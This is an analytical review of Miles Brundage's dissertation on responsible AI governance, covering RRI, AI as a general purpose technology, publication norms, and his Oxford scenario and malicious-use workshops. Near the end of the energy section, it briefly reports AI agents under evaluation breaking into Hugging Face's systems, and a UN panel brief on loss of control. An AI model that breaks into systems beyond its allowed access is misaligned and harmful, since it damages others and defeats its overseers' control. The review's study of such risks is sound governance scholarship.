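# Miles Brundage's dissertation "Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence"

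## The dissertation and the tradition of anticipatory governance

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as his doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University. It is about how researchers, companies and governments should steer the development of AI. Brundage takes his approach from responsible research and innovation (RRI), a framework in which researchers and funders consider the social effects of their work while they are doing it. RRI developed around nanotechnology and other emerging technologies of the 2000s. Its scholars had mostly worked separately from the people debating AI.

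Brundage earned his degree in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology, a multidisciplinary program he joined after working on energy policy in Washington. David Guston, director of the school that houses the program, chaired his committee. The other members were Erik Fisher, who studies what happens when social scientists work inside laboratories; Lauren Keeler, who ran a scenario workshop with Brundage; and Joanna Bryson, who had co-written earlier papers with him about AI and society. Brundage did much of the work in England. According to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration*, he had just defended his proposal when Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute offered him a fellowship in AI policy, which he held while finishing the degree.

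The committee approved the dissertation in April 2018, according to its title page, but the university did not publish it until December 2019. In between, Brundage took part in the release of GPT-2, a text-generating model from the AI company OpenAI, as he discloses in a footnote. The final version covers that episode up to November 2019. It therefore combines workshops from 2017 and a framework approved in 2018 with examples from later events.

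Brundage lists four contributions. He connects AI to responsible research and innovation (RRI), arguing that because AI is a general purpose technology, responsibility in the field depends heavily on how developers publish their systems and whether they cooperate. He also assesses existing efforts at AI governance by RRI's standards, tries out three methods for thinking about AI's future (scenario planning, expert elicitation and formal modeling) in short case studies, and proposes further work. By "governance" he means authoritative human decision-making about some topic or artifact, including both enforceable laws and codes of conduct whose only penalty is disapproval. This broad definition is useful to him because AI researchers make many of the decisions he cares about for themselves.

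### From technology assessment to RRI

The institutional history starts with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on the effects of new technologies until budget cuts ended it in the 1990s. Guston was an intern there in the summer of 1987. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, describes early technology assessment as expert cost-benefit analysis, in which specialists estimated what a technology would probably do and gave policymakers a supposedly value-free answer. Critics soon objected that people other than experts had a stake in the answer. Assessment also faced the Collingridge dilemma, formulated in 1980: a technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody knows much about its effects, and has become hard to change by the time the effects are plain. The Dutch and Danish governments at first imitated the American office, then became pioneers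 of public deliberation about technology. From the mid-1980s, Dutch practitioners also tried to build assessment into the design process.

The Human Genome Project set a different precedent. In the 1990s it funded research on the ethical, legal and social implications of its work, but that research ran in parallel with the science and had no fixed place within it. When Congress was considering a large investment in nanotechnology, Langdon Winner, a scholar of technology and society, told legislators that such research needed to be integrated much more deeply with the science. The resulting law did this in part, but Fisher and Mahajan's *Contradictory intent?* found an unresolved tension in it between the push for rapid technological implementation and the demand that society be given more consideration.

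The law led to two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, one of them at Arizona State. The National Science Foundation began funding that center in October 2005. *Toward Anticipatory Governance* describes its aim as "real-time technology assessment", meaning social research in close collaboration with the nanoscientists. Fisher and others placed social scientists and humanists in laboratories, where they prompted researchers to reflect on the social side of their work.

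Guston and his colleagues called the larger goal anticipatory governance. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines it as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Barben, Fisher and colleagues had divided it into foresight, engagement and integration in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (2008). Foresight means working out several plausible scenarios rather than predicting one future. Engagement brings members of the public into deliberation, and integration joins research in the social sciences and humanities to the laboratory work, as Guston explained in setting out the center's strategy.

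In Europe, the same concerns reached research funders. René von Schomberg, whom Brundage describes as a policy entrepreneur in the European Union, gave RRI an early definition in 2011 and led its integration into EU funding. One of Brundage and Guston's interviewees recalled von Schomberg's worry that research ethics had narrowed to offenses internal to science (fabrication, falsification and plagiarism) and neglected the social context of research. REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, notes that the European Commission also announced in 2011 that it would reorganize European research around RRI as part of its funding strategy, Horizon 2020. The novelty of RRI is disputed. Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, call the underlying ideas perennial and think they needed restating partly because talk of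 social responsibility in science had gone out of fashion.

### The four dimensions

Brundage uses the version of RRI that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013, which has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. This version built on anticipatory governance, whose three components are foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight is close to anticipation, and engagement to inclusion. Brundage does not match integration to a dimension, but it is probably closest to reflexivity, since social scientists were placed in laboratories to make researchers notice their assumptions. Responsiveness does not clearly derive from any one of the three. The frameworks are similar because Guston and Fisher also co-wrote *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* with Owen, Stilgoe and others, and there the dimensions are called anticipatory, reflective,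 deliberative and responsive. Two of Brundage's examiners had therefore helped write the framework he was applying, which is common for a doctorate but relevant to his conclusion that the framework is productive.

Anticipation is the deliberate exploration of different plausible futures for a technology. Brundage illustrates how little of it there had been in AI with a 2005 collection of essays on the field's next 25 years, which marked the anniversary of its main American association. The contributors mentioned neural networks only once, in passing, as one tool among many, though neural networks transformed the field from about 2012.

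Brundage takes care to distinguish this criticism from a complaint about bad forecasting. A forecaster commits to the likeliest outcome and succeeds if it happens. Someone who anticipates, in RRI's sense, considers several plausible outcomes and asks what people could do now to bring about the better ones or guard against the worse. This can be useful even if none of them happens. The distinction lets Brundage answer the worry that nobody can list in advance everything people will do with AI, because anticipation does not require a complete list. In one exercise he describes, experts did not foresee the face-swapped pornography that began to circulate while they were writing their report, but they were worried about fabricated media in general, and that was already a reason to prepare. However, he has no way to determine which futures people should have considered in 2005, and with hindsight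 almost any surprise can look like a failure of anticipation.

Reflexivity is awareness of one's own assumptions about a technology and its effects. On this point, Brundage cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which found that AI researchers disagreed markedly about how long certain developments would take but tended to believe wrongly that their colleagues agreed with them.

Inclusion means bringing the views and interests of affected people into decisions. Brundage contrasts two public engagement exercises that he observed firsthand. At NASA's events on asteroid policy, a representative sample of lay people learned the basics, worked through scenarios and put questions to experts. The experts replied in anonymous text so that participants would not be swayed by who was speaking. The 2016 White House workshops on AI, which were also meant to engage the public, consisted mostly of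 lectures followed by questions.

Responsiveness means changing what one does because of what the other three dimensions have shown. A set of British principles from 2011 held that designers should make it clear that a robot is a machine and should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users. Some entrepreneurs disregarded them. Brundage's example is Sophia, an animatronic robot that its makers presented as having interests of its own and to which Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship. He judges that responsiveness in AI has been minimal. His evidence for such a broad judgment is rather thin, consisting of a few cases like this one and some interviews in which researchers said that recruiting people to work on AI safety was still very hard. He also concedes that it is unclear how the new attention has affected everyday research practice.

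### A movement, and its questions for AI researchers

Brundage and Guston had also studied RRI as a social phenomenon. They completed their chapter, *Understanding the movements for responsible innovation* (2019), in 2014, drawing on interviews as well as the literature. Its central concept, from the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, is the scientific-intellectual movement, a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. RRI fits much of this description. Its advocates thought their colleagues were neglecting the social context of their work, and they responded by organizing conferences and founding a journal. But Brundage and Guston apply the label only "in part", because most such movements aim to change how scholars think, while RRI also aims to change what funders, companies and governments do. They also found the movement's boundaries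 hard to define.

In the dissertation, Brundage extends the description to campaigns for responsibility within AI and counts his own work as part of the movement. He is candid about this, and it means his assessment of the field is also advocacy. Calling these campaigns a movement explains why people who meet resistance write open letters together, but it doesn't establish whether the resistance was reasonable.

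An early attempt to bring RRI and AI together was Brundage's own. In 2015 he proposed that AI researchers and engineers ask themselves:

1. What effects could various kinds of AI have on society, and what follows for the goals of research now?
2. Which areas of life should AI serve, how urgently, and with what balance of basic and applied research?
3. What does the public want from AI, and what do citizens, policymakers, educators and others need to know about it?

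He loosely matches these questions to the four dimensions, linking the one about effects to anticipation and reflexivity, the one about areas of use to reflexivity and responsiveness, and the one about the public to inclusion. By 2019 he thought the list omitted publication and understated how many purposes a single AI system can serve. The dissertation therefore adds a fourth question: how can people prevent or limit malicious and other harmful uses of AI, and how can developers and others cooperate to publish and deploy such systems responsibly? A conscientious researcher working alone could start to answer the 2015 questions, but the question about misuse is harder to answer that way because one laboratory's caution achieves little if another soon releases an equivalent system.

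### Two objections

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that speculation about the future does much good. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) criticizes sentences that begin with a technology that might conceivably exist and end with a consequence that demands attention now, with the "if" dropped along the way. In one of his examples, the possibility that machines will some day act more and more on their own becomes a demand that legislators rewrite the criminal law now to make machines answerable for what they do. Nordmann thinks such arguments are credulous. He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for the technologies that are transforming the present.

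In that paper, Nordmann criticized the debate over human enhancement. He addressed anticipatory governance directly in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, where he uses fracking as a cautionary example. Fracking was an old idea, and it caught policymakers by surprise because they expected the energy mix to depend on the latest science. Nordmann does not object to preparedness. Firefighters who train for an airplane crashing into a nuclear plant are preparing for an accident in the world as we know it. But people in a society remade by a new technology would have absorbed the technology into their values and would judge it differently from us. He therefore argues that trying to anticipate such a society is incoherent and that passing judgment on it is paternalistic.

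Guston, whom Nordmann quotes, answers that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future to concentrate on the present may help to perpetuate present injustices. Urueña replies that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Anticipation can mean predicting the future, planning a route to a chosen goal, exploring alternatives, or examining the assumptions behind the futures that others already promote and the interests those futures serve. Nordmann's criticisms count against prediction, which the advocates of RRI also reject, and Urueña thinks they strengthen the case for the critical study of other people's promises. This seems right as far as it goes, but it raises a problem for Brundage. Urueña classes scenario planning, one of the dissertation's three methods, with the planning of routes to chosen goals, and points out that Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten themselves warned that using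 it narrowly can encourage the belief that technology follows a fixed course.

Nordmann's objection applies to some passages of the dissertation more than others. It is weaker where Brundage writes about the misuse of language models, because the "if" had already come true. By late 2019 anyone with an Internet connection could have GPT-2 produce text that often passed for human, and deception is a familiar problem. The objection is stronger against the debates Brundage surveys about machines far beyond human ability, though one can answer that a sufficiently bad outcome deserves some preparation even when it is unlikely.

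The other objection is about power. De Hoop, Pols and Romijn, in *Limits to responsible innovation* (2016), studied biofuel innovation in Hassan, in southern India, and found important barriers to innovating by RRI's values. They warn that RRI may become hollow and serve as a tool for "greenwashing" if its advocates ignore such limits. Brundage takes from them the point that the framework handles "diverging and even contradicting interests" badly. Tempels and Van den Belt (2016), also writing about biofuels, raise a related difficulty: anyone who takes the requirements of responsible innovation seriously ends up demanding global justice, and it is doubtful how much of that demand an innovation program can reasonably be expected to meet.

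Brundage never answers this directly. He comes closest in a comparison with energy policy, where interests conflict about as sharply as anywhere. Governments and researchers in that field have decades of data, shared scenarios, and bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that openly set out expert disagreement. Most of the climate problem remains, and Brundage allows that this may mean the critics are right. Yet energy policy routinely achieves some of its goals, such as reliable electricity and more efficient cars, and he finds it hard to imagine that progress on climate would have been easier without the shared analysis. On this view, disciplined anticipation might be necessary but not sufficient for governing AI well.

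Brundage also proposes using game theory, which RRI scholars had rarely used, to study conflicts among AI developers. Game theory could help when rivals would all gain from restraint but cannot trust one another to show it. It offers less to the people inclusion is supposed to protect, whose interests developers can ignore without consequence. The dissertation's experiments concentrate on anticipation and reflexivity and explore inclusion and responsiveness much less. Brundage recognizes the danger in this focus, warning that without wider participation, people might use the tools he recommends to entrench power.

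## The argument from AI's generality to responsible publication and cooperation

Brundage's reasons for concentrating on publication and cooperation start from the economic concept of a "general purpose technology", one of the few technologies, such as steam power and electricity, that seem to have driven whole eras of growth. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) sets out three criteria: many industries use the technology as an input, it has inherent potential for technical improvement, and progress in it makes those industries' own research and development more productive. Brundage also relies on Richard Lipsey and colleagues, who looked for a fairly distinct technological core, substantial room for improvement, a variety of applications, and spillovers. They accepted only about two dozen of the candidates they considered.

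Brundage finds the distinct core the most questionable of these criteria for AI, because researchers use tree search, reinforcement learning, clustering and other methods, and it isn't obvious that these make up one technology. He answers that AI broadly defined plausibly qualifies, and that other economists had made a case for deep learning (the training of neural networks with several hidden layers) on its own. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the doubt some support, describing AI as a composition of technological fields without precise boundaries.

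Lipsey's later work makes the criterion easier to meet. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, allow for a "closely related group of technologies" and treat electricity as one such group. It included the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and transmission lines, and no single one was the critical invention. Being a mixture of methods therefore doesn't rule AI out. They also regard generality as a matter of degree. In their view, the electronic computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite moment when it became one.

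Economists still disagree about whether AI is a general purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states that AI meets all three of the usual conditions, and an OECD paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, finds that generative AI appears to. But Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, argues that the early commercial applications were extremely profitable but narrow, and that AI needs further innovations before it can serve many sectors as a general purpose technology. In 2019, Brundage thought there was already enough evidence that AI was one. He also described AI as a field "definitionally oriented" toward building general purpose technologies, but this adds little to his case, since a field can aim at generality without achieving it.

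Brundage separates two senses of "general". In the economic sense, even a limited ability, such as learning to label images correctly, has uses across a huge range of settings. In the other sense, a single system can perform many tasks "out of the box", with little extra work for each. Both are matters of degree. He says he will concentrate on the economic sense, but his argument about publication often depends on the other one. Publishing a model that already writes poetry, prose and computer code gives everyone a working tool, whereas publishing a method with many applications gives a criminal only a starting point if each application takes months of separate engineering.

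### From generality to publication

Brundage draws five implications from AI's generality. He expects AI to affect society in many domains, as electricity did, though with a lag while businesses adapt. Nobody will be able to predict all of its uses, but governments and companies can choose to promote particular ones, for instance in mental health, manufacturing or agriculture. Progress in underlying capabilities deserves close attention because one advance opens up many applications. Better computer vision, for example, helps with surveillance, medical imaging and photo tagging. AI is also a dual-use technology, and criminals, terrorists, militaries and intelligence agencies will use it along with everyone else.

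Brundage calls generality only a prima facie reason to expect large social effects. For example, Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general purpose technology because people use them in astronomy, shops and hospitals, but lasers fitted into the existing economy without much disruption.

He then describes two more properties of AI. First, its inputs are concentrated. Talent is scarce, engineering know-how often stays inside companies, and leading laboratories routinely ran experiments on hundreds or thousands of computing cores when researchers elsewhere used fewer than a hundred. Second, AI is highly scalable, because copying a trained system costs far less than designing and training it, and companies can put the copies on billions of phones. Brundage warns that this could concentrate power, because sufficiently capable AI would let the owners of capital convert their capital directly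 into labor.

He does not number his steps, but across chapters 2 to 4 the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI is a general purpose technology, so a single advance or system can serve a very wide range of uses.
2. Developers cannot foresee all of these uses, and some will be harmful.
3. Few organizations can build the most capable systems, but copying a finished system costs little.
4. Developers therefore have most influence over misuse before they publish, and responsible AI depends heavily on norms about whether, when and how to do so.
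5. One developer's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent system, so developers also need to cooperate.
6. Publishing and cooperating well requires people to explore plausible futures and notice their own assumptions, which the field had done poorly up to 2019.
7. Better methods for anticipation and reflexivity are therefore a priority.

AI researchers had a strong norm of openness and personal reasons to publish, such as recognition, while the harm from misuse falls mostly on other people. Brundage's example is a rush of language model releases that propagandists exploit before anyone has built detection tools or warned the public. Cooperation between governments matters too. A country can use general computing power and technical skill for almost any purpose, so its rivals may see its investment in AI as a military threat, and it needs a credible way to show them that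 the investment isn't one. Brundage does not claim that publication matters more than how companies deploy particular products, or that the problem is unique to AI. Biologists and computer security researchers had argued about openness for years.

Those precedents suggest that the argument depends less on generality than Brundage implies. Electricity is the standard example of a general purpose technology, but publication norms are not central to using it responsibly, because power stations can't be copied and shared like software. Conversely, a computer security researcher who finds a flaw in one program faces a serious decision about whether to publish it, even though the flaw has a single use. The argument depends at least as much on how easily AI can be copied. Generality makes the decision to publish harder, because withholding a general system prevents many good uses along with the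 bad ones.

If AI's generality keeps developers from foreseeing how people will use a system, it is also unclear how anticipation can help them decide whether to publish it. Brundage's distinction between anticipation and prediction partly answers this, because a general worry about fabricated media, for instance, is reason enough to fund detection tools. But to decide whether to withhold a system, developers need at least a rough idea of how likely and how serious the harms are, which is already a kind of prediction. Nearly every general system has some plausible harmful uses and many plausible good ones, so a list of plausible futures won't separate the systems they should publish from those they shouldn't.

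Two parts of Brundage's account help with the difficulty of foreseeing how AI will be used. Capabilities may be easier to predict than uses, though experts disagree widely about capabilities too. Staged release, in which developers publish smaller versions of a model first, lets them observe some of what they would otherwise have to predict. But they learn only about the versions they have released, and the larger ones may behave differently.

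When the inputs needed to build a system are concentrated in a handful of organizations, few parties have to agree to hold it back. But the system is easy to copy, so any one of them can end the restraint by publishing. So nearly all of them have to agree, and the agreement lasts only until more organizations can afford to build the same thing. Brundage notes in a footnote that GPT-2 differed from earlier models mainly in scale, which made some coordination possible among the organizations with the most computing power. He thinks staged release is less obviously relevant to a new algorithm. Concentration therefore probably makes it feasible to coordinate on delaying a system's spread, but not on controlling it permanently.

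Cheap copying is also less of a problem if developers never give out copies of their models. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it can still monitor its users and withdraw the service. But this leaves power with the company, and any agreement among a few rich developers likewise leaves power with them.

### AI governance up to 2019

Brundage describes growing research on fairness, accountability and transparency, more work on safety (both for driverless cars and for hypothetical future systems), many new government reports and strategies, and collective efforts such as the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups. He judges this activity by the four dimensions of RRI and finds it lacking in each.

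On anticipation, Brundage found many roadmaps and predictions but no common method, and little effort to fit them into a framework for decisions. This work focused more on technical trends and extreme outcomes than on the indirect effects of an increasingly automated society. He cites China's rise in AI as one failure of anticipation, since it hardly appeared in the literature on AI governance until a few years before he wrote.

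Brundage's argument about reflexivity rests almost entirely on the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which researchers wrongly assumed that others shared their timelines. The same respondents' views of AI's overall impact ranged from near certainty that it would be very bad to certainty that it would be very good. Brundage suggests that researchers seldom discussed their assumptions openly and that many were absorbed in their next paper. The survey is good evidence that researchers misjudged their colleagues' forecasts, but weaker evidence about how well they understood the effects of their own work, which is also part of reflexivity.

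Brundage's model for inclusion is NASA's series of forums on asteroids, which included two in-person events and an online discussion. NASA had several real options to choose among, and the organizers prepared the introductory material carefully. At the 2016 White House workshops on AI, he heard a fairly narrow range of opinions about the future, and what the audience learned seemed to depend on the habits of individual speakers. His university took part in the NASA project, and he helped facilitate its Phoenix event and participated in two of the White House workshops. The comparison is a little unfair, because public engagement was only one purpose of the workshops and they were not built around a specific decision. He notes that people in AI often took "inclusion" to mean gender and racial diversity within the field. He supports that aim but thinks affected communities also need direct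 input into design.

Given this criticism, it is surprising that his own studies consult mainly experts. He explains that AI work was concentrated among what he estimates were only thousands of researchers and hundreds of policy analysts, and that the wider public knew little about it. He therefore began with the experts, while insisting that public engagement was a priority for others to take up. This was a sensible way to reach the people making the decisions. The public's lack of knowledge is a less convincing reason, because the NASA forums he admires taught their participants what they needed to know.

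On responsiveness, he objects that most principles for AI were too abstract to change anyone's daily work. Under the Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Almost any researcher could agree with this and carry on as before. More technical work had a similar problem. Specialists had analyzed the trade-offs between different definitions of fairness, but developers had no settled norms for applying those definitions.

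Brundage also describes a "politics of novelty", in which people present a technology as new when they want funding and as ordinary when someone proposes to govern it. Others said it was too early to govern AI. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) had already pointed out that people used AI whenever they used a search engine or the voice recognition on their phones.

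The review is a narrative by one author. Brundage states no rule for choosing which efforts to discuss and no scale for scoring them, so someone else could reach a milder verdict from the same material. He also compares inclusion with one well-run exercise from another field but gives no benchmark for reflexivity. Without a similar survey of, say, biologists, it is hard to know whether AI researchers were unusually mistaken about their colleagues.

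### The comparison with energy, then and now

Brundage uses energy policy as a systematic benchmark for anticipation. He singles out the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects and analyzes data on energy market prices and volumes. He wrote that AI had "nothing remotely resembling an IPCC or EIA". Analysts often started from scratch and had no standard set of scenarios to compare their claims against.

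This was slightly too strong even in 2019, since Brundage cites the AI Index, which compiles statistics about the field. By 2026 the part about the IPCC is also out of date. The nations at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in England, commissioned a series of scientific assessments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), part of that series, had guidance from over 100 independent experts. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's (2026) summary, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the authors had full discretion over the content. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the report sets out scenarios and forecasts but makes no specific policy recommendations.

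The UN has also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the UN, the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the organization's mandate. US opposition matters for Brundage's hopes of cooperation because several leading AI developers are American.

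In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the panel with the IPCC. Each IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and governments help set the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries. The AI panel must report every year and is supposed to be independent of governments. Annual reporting suits the pace of AI but leaves less time for review. The resolution that set up the panel left its procedures undefined, and four of the panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies.

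The closest counterpart to the EIA is probably Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI's computing power, costs and capabilities. It is much weaker because, unlike the EIA, it is not a government agency but a private organization, and it has to estimate much of what companies do not disclose.

These institutions are too new to test Brundage's suggestion that disciplined anticipation might be necessary for governing AI well, and they have not removed the underlying difficulty. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, a problem close to the Collingridge dilemma.

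The panel's first thematic brief is closer to what Brundage had in mind. It concerns a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident showed from where similar mechanisms might lead in more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. This is anticipation in RRI's sense, though it came after the event. The incident also shows a limit of Brundage's emphasis on publication. The agents did the damage while their developer was still evaluating them, so norms about when to publish would not have prevented it.

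## What the workshops, surveys and models found

Brundage tried his three methods on a small scale. He ran two workshops in Oxford in 2017, one with a survey attached. He then worked on a short exercise in game theory and an agent-based model that he never finished. He chose these methods to strengthen anticipation and reflexivity.

### The scenario workshop

Scenario planning is a structured group exercise that builds several contrasting futures to test decisions against them. Royal Dutch Shell pioneered it for corporate strategy, and advocates of the method credit it with helping the company react quickly to the 1970s oil crisis. Brundage thought it suited AI because the field was changing fast and experts disagreed about much, including what counts as AI. Other writers had already published AI scenarios, but they rarely explained how they had chosen the factors that varied, or what decision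 the scenarios were meant to inform.

In June 2017 Brundage and Lauren Keeler brought 11 people together at the Future of Humanity Institute. He picked them largely because they were already involved in debates about AI's future and lived nearby, and most were white men. The group argued over which features of the future were most uncertain, most important and most open to influence, and settled on two. One was whether countries and companies would develop AI competitively or cooperatively. The other was "securitization", the extent to which governments and others see and treat AI as a security matter, for instance by classifying research or restricting exports. Small groups then sketched a world for each combination of the two.

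| | High cooperation | Low cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High securitization** | "Collective Security" or "AI Arms Control": fear of malware and of attacks by small groups drives cooperation. Governments, large technology companies and diplomats matter most, and universities matter less. | No name: countries such as the United States and China compete through cyber-conflict and drone warfare. Governments nationalize AI work, restrict exports and watch closely for rogue projects. |
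| **Low securitization** | "Moderate AI Progress for the Public Good" or "Nice Happy-Clappy World": companies compete on products but cooperate on research, and taxes spread the wealth. | "The Market for AI": investors remain important, companies sell everything as a service, and they automate whatever they can collect data about. |

The grid's main merit is that it separates whether governments treat AI as a security matter from how much countries and companies compete, which people had tended to conflate. Governments can treat AI as a security matter and still cooperate, as they do in arms control, and companies can compete fiercely while governments take little interest. Participants also placed analogies on the grid, including the Manhattan Project, the International Space Station and a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory of the kind Brundage later proposed. The main lesson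 he drew was that decisions made now affect who will have power over AI later. For example, if governments treat AI as a security matter, academics may lose influence to them.

Choosing the two dimensions took so long that the scenarios remained collections of facts and analogies. The group never turned them into narratives or compared them, and never used them to test decisions, which is the method's purpose. Shahar Avin, who ran the other Oxford workshop with Brundage, later wrote that workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI's future (Avin 2024). He added that they have to be realistic, integrative and driven by data, requirements that the June workshop at best began to meet.

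Brundage had sent Keeler six written hypotheses in advance. One was that participants would become less confident about the futures they expected. The survey asked people to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 (no better than choosing at random) to 100. The mean was 58.75 before the workshop and 58.59 after. With so few people, the survey could have detected only a very large effect, so this is weak evidence that the workshop changed nothing. The average could also have stayed about the same because some people's confidence rose while others' fell, and several of the questions were about the present, so discussing the future was unlikely to make people less confident in their answers to them. Four of the other five hypotheses were about a modeling exercise, either on its own or compared with the workshop, but the people who did the modeling never answered the same survey.

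The written comments were more encouraging. One participant reported a better appreciation of China's role, and another had started to consider a wider variety of scenarios. A third had learned things but was not sure that any preferences had changed.

Brundage also tried to check whether the workshop had turned up anything new. He reasoned that if existing policy analyses ignored the possibilities it raised, the workshop had exposed a weakness in them. He searched two influential documents, the White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and Ryan Calo's 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, for words about terrorism, crime and international cooperation. Neither contained the word "terrorist", and crime came up only in connection with criminal justice and war crimes. The White House report had some discussion of international cooperation, but little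 on specific ideas like a CERN for AI.

This is a weak test. A word search shows whether authors used a term, but not whether their recommendations would still work if what it describes happened. Both documents also discussed cybersecurity, as Brundage notes. "Terrorist" is an odd proxy for securitization, which is mostly about what governments do. More importantly, a gap in the literature doesn't show that this workshop was needed to find it. Four months earlier, at the workshop with Avin, Brundage had spent two days discussing criminal and terrorist uses of AI, so he would have known to look for them anyway.

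### What nine people thought in 2017

Nine people answered the survey both before and after the June workshop. One question asked by what year they saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do most tasks better and more cheaply than human workers. The mean answer was 2048. Brundage found this similar to the mid-century dates in the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, although his respondents mostly worked on policy or were early in their careers.

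The match is loose, because Grace and colleagues had asked about machines that outperform people at every task, which is a harder milestone, and because one outlier can shift a mean of nine answers by years. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers gave quite different answers depending on whether the question fixed the year or the probability.

These dates no longer reflect current opinion. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. AI has advanced so much since then that even the 2023 survey is a poor guide to what researchers think in 2026. *scenario planning for ai x risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Grace and colleagues' judgment that these experts "are not accurate forecasters across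 the range of questions we ask". The post recommends scenario planning for evaluating strategies and finding the right questions to forecast, which is close to Brundage's reason for trying it.

The more original questions were about openness. Eight of the nine respondents thought the field was mostly open in 2017, and the ninth thought it was completely open. For the future, two wanted the field to be completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture and four mostly closed. Brundage tentatively suggests that experts agree about the field's present norms but differ about what should happen. He sees the same pattern in their views of government. Seven thought the US government was somewhat involved in AI and two very involved, but they again differed over what they wanted.

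Another of his results fits this poorly. When asked how concentrated AI capabilities already were, five people answered highly concentrated, three an even mix and one mostly distributed. These answers about the present were nearly as scattered as those about how concentrated capabilities should be (four for mostly distributed, two for an even mix and three for mostly concentrated). If Brundage set this result aside because concentration is not a norm, his finding would amount to little more than the observation that everyone knew AI researchers published openly. The agreement about government may also be partly due to the questionnaire, which offered only three answers, with "somewhat involved" in the middle.

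The survey question was about how open the field should be around the time that high-level machine intelligence arrives, so the four votes for a mostly closed field are not votes against open publication in 2017. People with the same values could also answer differently because they pictured that moment differently, so the disagreement may have been partly about facts.

### The "Bad Actors" workshop and its warnings

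The February workshop, "Bad Actors and Artificial Intelligence", had much more influence. It used expert elicitation, a systematic way of gathering and comparing experts' judgments where data are lacking. Brundage and Avin brought together about three dozen specialists in areas such as cybersecurity, machine learning, counterterrorism and autonomous weapons to discuss how people might deliberately misuse AI. They had asked experts beforehand which topic most needed a workshop and circulated a list of possible misuses for comment.

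On the first day, speakers gave presentations and small groups discussed which risks were worth worrying about. On the second day, a smaller group agreed to produce a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. After a year of further research and comments on drafts, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

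In formal expert elicitation, each expert gives probabilities that others can compare and later check. This workshop was less formal, and Brundage reports near-unanimity on some countermeasures and deep controversy over others without giving tallies, and nobody can now score the group's judgments. He concedes that the broad agreement on which misuses were plausible might reflect overconfidence. He also learned that proposals about openness were the most contentious in the AI community, which is awkward for a framework that depends on changing publication norms.

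Brundage and colleagues considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. One existing threat is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message tailored to one victim. It works better than mass mailing but takes skilled labor, so AI that did the research and writing would let criminals tailor messages to huge numbers of people. In politics, they warned of fabricated videos of leaders and automated disinformation aimed at the people most susceptible to it. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

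Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Earlier in November, the agency's chief executive had blamed old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a far larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

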